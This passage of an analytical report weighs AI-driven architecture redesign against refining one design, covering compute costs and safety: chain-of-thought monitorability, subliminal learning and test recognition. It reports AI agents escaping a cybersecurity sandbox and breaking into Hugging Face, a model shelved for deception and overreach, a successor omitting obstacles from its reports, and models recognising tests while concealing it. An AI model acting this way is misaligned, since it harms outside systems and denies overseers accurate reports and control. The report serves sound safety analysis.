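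OpenAI's experience in August shows how quickly a company can move chips to other work. On 7 August it had early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week the reinforcement learning compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to its other classes of model rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. The figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

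Computing time moved between models that OpenAI already had, with working code, data and tests, so this does not show that a lab can change designs in a week. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, and nobody pretrained a new model. OpenAI also did not measure whether the substitute work was as valuable as the work it replaced, although researchers told the company that they had found other uses for the chips.

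As the episode shows, a lab that tests an unproven architecture gives up whatever another project would have achieved with the same chips, which could have been reassigned within days. If agents get better at refining the current model, that alternative becomes more valuable and the lab gives up more by running the trial, even though the price of a chip hasn't changed. The formula at the start of this section leaves this out because it treats compute as a fixed expense.

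### When would AI labour cut the compute cost too?

Suppose the 40%-labour redesign spends the other 60% of its budget on compute. If AI made labour eight times cheaper, the redesign would cost 65% of what it did before. If AI also halved the compute needed, it would cost 0.40/8 + 0.60/2, or 35%. The redesign prediction is much stronger if AI can reduce compute this way, and there are a few ways it might.

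More efficient training lowers the barrier to a new design only to the extent that the new design can use the gains. A better way of choosing training data would probably help any architecture, while a faster kernel for one kind of attention helps only models that use it. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves threefold a year, so the same result needs about a third of the compute a year later. But the savings apply to the old design as well, and labs have mostly used them to train bigger models, which is why the most expensive run keeps getting more expensive.

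Better prediction from small runs would help more than running more agents to produce more candidates. Suppose five of 100 candidate designs would be better at full size, and a small test passes four of those five and 20% of the other 95. That leaves 23 candidates, four of them good, so the lab needs nearly six large runs for each success. If the test passed only 5% of the bad designs, about nine candidates would remain and the lab would need just over two large runs for each success. Producing more candidates wouldn't change either ratio.

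Agents already save compute by stopping bad runs early. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that edits the code for training a small language model on a single GPU. By abandoning unpromising runs, it learned up to 2.4 times as much from the same budget, and it outperformed human experts on that benchmark. Stopping early works well when a bad design performs badly from the start, but it risks discarding a design that learns slowly at first and later overtakes the old one.

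Another possibility is to predict results without running the experiment. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, found that running experiments dominates the cost of training research agents by reinforcement learning. Many agents can share the same chips while they write, because the chips process their text in batches, but each experiment needs its own machine until it finishes. They therefore used a world model to predict what an experiment would have returned. Agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters trained this way outperformed open models with 48 and 120 billion on tests that weren't part of their training. But a world model learns from past experiments, so it would probably be least reliable for an architecture unlike any it was trained on.

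A lab could also distil its old model into the new architecture, with full access to the probabilities that outsiders don't see. Alibaba built its small Qwen3 models by distilling from its larger ones, and *Athanor*'s agents matched the result with public data that had itself come largely from stronger models. A lab that distils its own model might save at least as much compute as Epoch AI guessed that followers save. Distillation can teach the new model what the old one knows, but to show that the new architecture can go further, the lab still has to train the new model beyond its teacher.

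Copying weights directly would save more, but only where the two designs match. A lab that changes only the attention layers could keep the weights of the other layers and retrain briefly so that the old and new layers work together. The saving shrinks as more of the model changes, and a design without stacked layers could probably reuse almost none of the weights.

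## How would each outcome affect the chance to fix safety mistakes?

A lab that copies its old model's weights into a new one saves compute, but it also copies any flaws in them. Starting again with a new design may remove a flaw or add one that nobody knows how to detect, so the safer choice depends on how likely each outcome is and whether the lab would notice the flaw.

### Time to study, or a chance to start again

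The safety argument for keeping a design is that researchers get to know it. They can build tools that read the model's internal activity, learn which tests predict its behaviour with customers, and compare each version with the one before. When behaviour changes, it has only a few possible causes. After a change of architecture, the lab has almost no records of how the new system fails, despite having years of them for the old one.

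The argument for redesign is that some flaws may be very hard to train out. Further post-training can stop a bad habit in the situations the training covers but leave it in place elsewhere. New designs can also bring new ways to check for flaws. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that progress in alignment has mostly been intertwined with general progress in AI. One of his examples is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which labs could not have done if they had frozen their training methods in 2023, before they learned to train reasoning models.

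A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose each redesign has a 50% chance of removing an existing flaw and a 10% chance of putting a flaw into a sound model. If x is the chance that the current model is flawed, the chance for the next one is

0.5x + 0.1(1 − x)

Over many redesigns, the chance that the current model is flawed settles at 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%. Redesigning therefore helps a little, since a lab that starts at 20% and never redesigns stays there. But the chance that the first model or at least one of the next ten is flawed is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or 72%. The 17% is the relevant figure if a lab can always withdraw a bad model, and the 72% if one bad model could do permanent damage.

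The lab that keeps its design can also lower its risk. If studying the design gives it a one-in-ten chance per generation of finding and fixing the flaw, the 20% falls to 7% after ten generations. If the redesigning lab has tests that catch nine out of ten new flaws before anyone uses the model, its 72% falls to 28%, mostly because of the flaw it may have started with. These probabilities are invented, but with numbers like these the quality of the tests matters more than how often the design changes.

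Studying a model also takes time, and automated research may not leave enough of it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) warns that systems could go from human-level to strongly superhuman so quickly that people have little chance to learn from one generation before the next arrives. If research goes eight times faster, three months spent studying a model is enough time for what used to be two years of progress. The design may be the same by then, but the newest model will be much more capable than the one the researchers studied.

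### Readable reasoning as a test case

The calculation assumes that a frozen design keeps its safety properties. The best-documented of these is readable written reasoning, or chain of thought, which developers can have another model read to flag problems. Pachocki explains that this works because a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning if training rewards only the result. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users partly to avoid pressure to make it look nicer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that the property might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

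Written reasoning seems to be becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, has tracked the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. Its December 2026 paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

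OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) looks for causes of changes in monitorability. The researchers could not measure monitorability directly, so they measured how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning and how far it can control what its written reasoning looks like. The first matters because a model that can solve a problem silently has less need to write out its reasoning. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved silent problem-solving, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

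The link to pretraining means that freezing a design might not preserve this safety property, because a lab could weaken it just by pretraining the same architecture better. OpenAI measures pretraining by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a base model is about the next token. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. If that is right, conditions were unusually favourable for readable reasoning in the years when labs first came to rely on it. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on. But draganover's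 forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with stronger silent reasoning.

A change of architecture can have the same effect, though it doesn't have to. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers more than once before writing the next token, and so does more computation that nobody can read. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) describes press reports that OpenAI limits its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. The post also repeats an argument that looping is not the real issue, because a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model.

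*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives that argument some support. The researchers checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the factor that decided its answer. In a small looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, going from four loops to eight cut their measure of this by nearly half on logic problems and by about a fifth on engineering, though trends were weaker or different in some other subjects. Looped models did not do substantially worse than ordinary models of the same size or depth, so the amount of computation that isn't written out may matter more than the architecture.

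A lab that loses monitorability may be able to get it back without abandoning the design. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra post-training that keeps more information about a model's output in its reasoning. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy any particular one. It substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had degraded in several ways, and improved it in models they had not degraded. It isn't yet known whether the method would work as well on a frontier model, or keep working as pretraining improves.

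Access to a model's internals could also replace readable reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason in words with models that reason in internal numbers. They gave the models hints and tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on one. The type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words. So a developer might still be able to oversee a design with no readable reasoning. But it would have to refit its tools for reading internals to each new network, and an outside auditor who sees only text could not use them.

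AI systems may also choose the next design. Lermen points out that an automated researcher optimising for efficiency might adopt methods whose reasoning is harder to read. A lab can measure the compute savings precisely, but it can measure the loss of readability only with rough proxies like those in Wang's study. Unless someone requires readability, the agents have little reason to preserve it.

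### What a new design inherits

A lab that adopts a new architecture will probably still reuse most of its training data, which took years to collect and clean and doesn't depend on the architecture. If the data contains many examples of people overstating their results, the new model will learn from them too. Reusing data can also help, since some labs include texts meant to encourage good behaviour. But Pachocki thinks a model that starts out with generally good habits can still learn to bend its reasoning towards a goal if enough later training rewards it for reaching very hard ones.

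Written specifications carry over to a new design most easily, because they are documents. A lab writes down how its model should behave, and a grader, usually another AI system, rewards answers that fit. But a new model may interpret the same text differently. This summer about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that clearly went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. If a specification can affect one family of models so unevenly, a lab can't assume that it will affect the next family in the same way.

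Evaluations carry over too, and they are more useful than specifications because they measure what a model does. Running the same tests on the old and new designs can show whether something obvious has got worse. But the old tests were designed to find old failures, and capable models can often recognise a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that tools reading Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity detected signs that it recognised a test in 29% of test transcripts, while the model mentioned this in about 1%. Those tools had to be fitted to that particular model, so a lab that has just changed its architecture may not have them when it most needs to know whether it can trust its test results.

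The least visible way a redesigned model can inherit flaws is through the AI systems that redesign it. These systems write the new training code, generate some of the data and grade many of the answers. If an old model used as a grader scores confident reports of success slightly too highly, it will reward that habit in any model it grades, whatever the architecture. This is a mundane version of the poisoning that Chan and colleagues warn about, and it requires no intent.

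### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the generated data doesn't always prevent this, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

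They repeated the experiment with a more serious trait, using a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after they trained it to write insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from a normal model.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, but it did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had started training from the same initial weights. This seems to be because the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs pushes its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's moved, so the student picks up the trait too. Training on the same numbers would not pass the trait to a network whose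 weights are arranged differently.

This is a point in favour of redesign. A lab that keeps refining one base model and trains each version on data from the last leaves this channel open, and neither people nor software will find anything suspicious in the data. A new architecture with fresh initial weights should close it, but the student would still learn from what the data visibly contains. The agents in the *Athanor* experiment rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct, so even visible faults may get through. The hidden effect may also be weaker in practice than in the owl experiments, which used deliberately created traits and data from a single teacher, because real training data is much more mixed.

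### A finished model that OpenAI gave up

Finding a flaw is useful only if the lab is willing to act on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

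Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Those tasks matter most for automating research, so the model OpenAI withheld from customers could have been valuable to its own staff as well.

Pachocki wrote in early September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, thanks to methods OpenAI had long worked on. The next version in the same series scored worse. Its version number suggests a refinement of the same design, though OpenAI may have changed more than that. If it was a refinement, safety gains can be lost within one design, between models released or due for release only weeks apart.

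The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, at most nine weeks after the announcement. Designing, testing and pretraining a new base model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have either reused an existing base or had the next one well under way. In both cases, discarding a finished model delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than a year because another model was nearly ready. A lab that spent two years refining a single base model, as in the extreme version of lock-in, could discard its latest round of post-training with just as little delay, but if the base itself were flawed, the lab could fall back only on older models.

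The delay brought OpenAI modest gains. OpenAI reported at the launch that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had avoided releasing a worse model but had not clearly produced a better-aligned one, although the model's pretraining had improved a great deal. Jackson objects that a private company should not make such decisions.

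### Could AI researchers redo the safety work each time?

People who expect frequent redesign can reply that if agents can build a new architecture cheaply, they could also rebuild its safety tools, rerun the tests and look for new flaws. OpenAI wrote in September that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and gave this as one reason for building one. Chan and colleagues offer some early evidence, reporting that AI systems have produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem.

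Agents do look suited to part of the work. They can adapt test software, run thousands of simulated workplace tasks and fit tools for reading a network's internals to a new set of weights, though all of this uses chips. They can also write machine-checked proofs that the surrounding software won't crash. But nobody can yet write "the model is honest" as a statement to prove. Comparing outputs with the old version's, the usual way to check ported software, doesn't help either, because an honest model and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test would give the same answers on the test.

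Lermen mainly argues that automation favours capability research because its results are easier to measure. An agent that makes a model better at coding gets a score within hours, while one that makes it less deceptive needs someone to define deception, build a test the model doesn't recognise, and judge the result. The automated safety successes so far may reflect the same bias toward measurable problems. Lermen describes an Anthropic project in which agents worked on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, where researchers can measure how much of the strong model's ability the training recovers. Success there is weaker evidence that agents can handle questions with no such measure, such as what a model should do when two people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

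Someone also has to check the safety researchers. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents writing 1,000 tokens a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people working full-time could read roughly 100 million words a day. People would see about one ten-thousandth of the output, and AI systems would have to choose and summarise what they see. This could work if those systems are reliable, but producing a reliable overseer is one of the problems the research is supposed to solve. Toner and colleagues add that competition will push companies to automate quickly even if they consider the loss of oversight undesirable.

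OpenAI says in the same September report that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that it will slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. It had recently done so, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

Such pauses would be harder to accept if agents sped up engineering more than safety checks. Suppose a new design used to need six months of engineering and two months of checks. If agents make the engineering eight times faster and the checks only twice as fast, the engineering takes about three weeks and the checks a month. The checks would then take up more than half of the schedule instead of a quarter, and a lab with a rival only weeks behind would be tempted to cut them short.
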